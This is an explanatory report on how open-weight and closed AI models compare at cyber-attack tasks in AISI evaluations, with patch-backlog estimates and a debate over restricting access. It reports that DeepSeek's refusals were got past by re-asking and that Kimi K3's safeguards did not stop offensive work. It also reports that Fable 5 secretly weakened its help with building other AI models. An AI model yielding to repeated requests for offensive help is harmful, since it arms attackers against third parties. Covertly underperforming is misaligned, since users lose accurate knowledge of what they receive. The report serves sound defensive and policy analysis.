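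A Chinese developer released GLM‑5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well on the separate tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main range, a 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4‑Pro, trailed by five months on the tasks and did worse on the range. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

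Refusals were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4‑Pro sometimes declined a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could afford many more failures with an open model.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier could handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind could handle tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them.

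A later test suggests that they had not done so yet. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. But it finished a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block offensive work. The evaluation measured the gap in scores rather than months, so it neither confirms nor replaces the July estimate.

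The gap between open-weight and closed models looks smaller on easier work. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had eight models search a small web application for 15 flaws that its maintainers had recently fixed. The open models trailed the best closed ones, but not by much. The researchers work for the security company Hacktron and tested only one application. They wanted an alternative in case a government banned the model they used or its developer tightened the safeguards without telling them.

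Meanwhile, closed models keep improving. In December, AISI reported that GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT‑5.6 Sol had always failed. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router that made the attack easier, so the result doesn't show that a model can break into any well-defended company. Still, an open model that caught up with Sol would be some way behind the Astra models. Restrictions on the newest abilities may therefore stay useful for months longer than restrictions on older ones.

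### What defenders could patch in the meantime

Take Anthropic's estimate of 3,900 serious open-source flaws as the starting backlog, and suppose that people find another 300 each month. If maintainers patch P flaws a month, the backlog after t months is

3,900 + (300 − P)t

as long as some flaws remain to be patched. The table uses three speeds. The slowest, 75 a month, treats all the serious open-source patches Anthropic had counted by 22 May as a month's work. The fastest, 3,000 a month, is roughly the pace of the Claude Security customers, although their patches were not all for serious flaws. The middle speed is an assumption.

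| Patches a month | Patched after 4 months | Still open | Patched after 7 months | Still open |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75 | 300 | 4,800 | 525 | 5,475 |
| 600 | 2,400 | 2,700 | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 5,100 | About 0 | 6,000 | About 0 |

Maintainers would need to patch 1,275 flaws a month to clear the backlog before a substitute arrives in four months, or about 860 a month if it arrives in seven. If they patch only 75 a month, the backlog will grow for as long as the restriction lasts. Three more months of delay would then bring only 225 more patches, while the list of known but unpatched flaws would grow by 675. Anyone who stole that list would have thousands of ways to attack.

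Finding existing flaws faster doesn't make the software worse, but it does little good until someone writes patches and users install them. If users take two months to install a patch, only patches written in the first two months of a four-month window protect anyone by its end. At 600 flaws patched a month, users would be protected from 1,200 flaws by then instead of 2,400.

When patching is the bottleneck, giving the model to more people who look for flaws adds little, and paying for repairs adds more. Mozilla's well-staffed Firefox team shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. In June, OpenAI began helping volunteer maintainers through *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which engineers review the model's findings before passing them on and help write the patches. Anthropic supports a similar effort by the Open Source Security Foundation. Maintainers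 can also patch the most dangerous flaws first, which would prevent more attacks than the table's totals suggest.

### The dispute over narrow and wide access

Anthropic defended its narrow release of Mythos Preview by saying that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. It wanted the organisations that maintain the most important software to get a head start. The argument holds even if some defenders lack the model, because a repair to a common encryption library also protects hospitals outside Glasswing. It is weaker for flaws in a hospital's own systems, which no Glasswing partner will look for.

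The narrow release did not last long. Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards, less than three weeks after saying it had yet to release such models to the public. Critics had suspected from the start that the secrecy was partly marketing. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Mythos was a turning point or an ordinary improvement with a lot of hype, and treats Mozilla's 271 flaws as important evidence. Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests are evidence against his claim, because in May Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the ranges AISI used.

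OpenAI argues for giving vetted access to many more people because it expects attackers to use AI at great speed and scale soon, and thinks trusted defenders "everywhere" need the best tools first. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) extends this approach from finding flaws to patching them, with tools meant for every organisation, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part. Wide access helps defenders find more of the local flaws that a narrow programme misses, but each new user is another possible leak, and vetting has to work at a larger scale. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed, because OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Cyber to selected customers first and Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals.

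Another objection is that these schemes give a few companies too much power. IlSoftware.it reports that open-source developers accused Anthropic of widening the gap between large laboratories and independent groups over a safeguard in Fable 5 that secretly weakened the model's help with building other AI models. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible. The complaint was not about cyber tiers, but part of it applies to them. A developer that chooses its partners also influences which security companies can sell the best products. It may also know things that others don't. In May, Anthropic held 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. A short delay was reasonable when the maintainers were overloaded, but it left one company with valuable secret knowledge about other people's software.

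Others hold that restrictions mainly delay defenders. According to a passage Willison (2026) shared in June about the prompts behind the US government's ban on Fable 5, defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and a developer can't remove this ability from a model without making it worse at repairs. Some researchers feel that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA.

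Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the task. If an open model can already do it, refusing to help slows defenders and barely hinders attackers. For the hardest exploits, where Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading models, a restriction still holds back attackers who have no other source. A developer could therefore retest open models regularly and stop restricting each ability once an open model matches it. Defenders whom the vetting mistakenly rejects would still lack the newest abilities they need.

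### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can find out whether a scheme works roughly as its developer claims without putting a price on every attack. The following evidence would help a lot.

| Question | Evidence that would count | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does the restricted model add anything? | An outsider's test of it against public and open models, with the same tasks, tools and budget | A total of flaws found with the restricted model alone |
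| Do defenders fix what they find? | For each flaw, the dates of the report, the patch and widespread installation, with the maintainer's severity rating | The number of flaws reported |
| Does the restriction prevent attacks? | Accounts refused or removed that investigators later tied to attacks, and attack rates on software scanned early and late | The number of requests blocked |
| How much legitimate work does it block? | Independent experts' ratings of a random sample of blocked and allowed requests, reported separately for security and biology users | A fall in total blocks |
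| How long do defenders wait? | The typical wait and the longest tenth of waits, including appeals and repeat applications | A target review time |
| Can attackers get the same help elsewhere? | Dated tests of open models on the restricted tasks, repeated after each major release | One average lag for all cyber work |
| Who gets in? | Approvals and rejections by size, country and type of applicant | A list of well-known partners |
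| When will the restriction end? | A published condition for lifting it, and a record of the developer acting on it | A promise to widen access over time |
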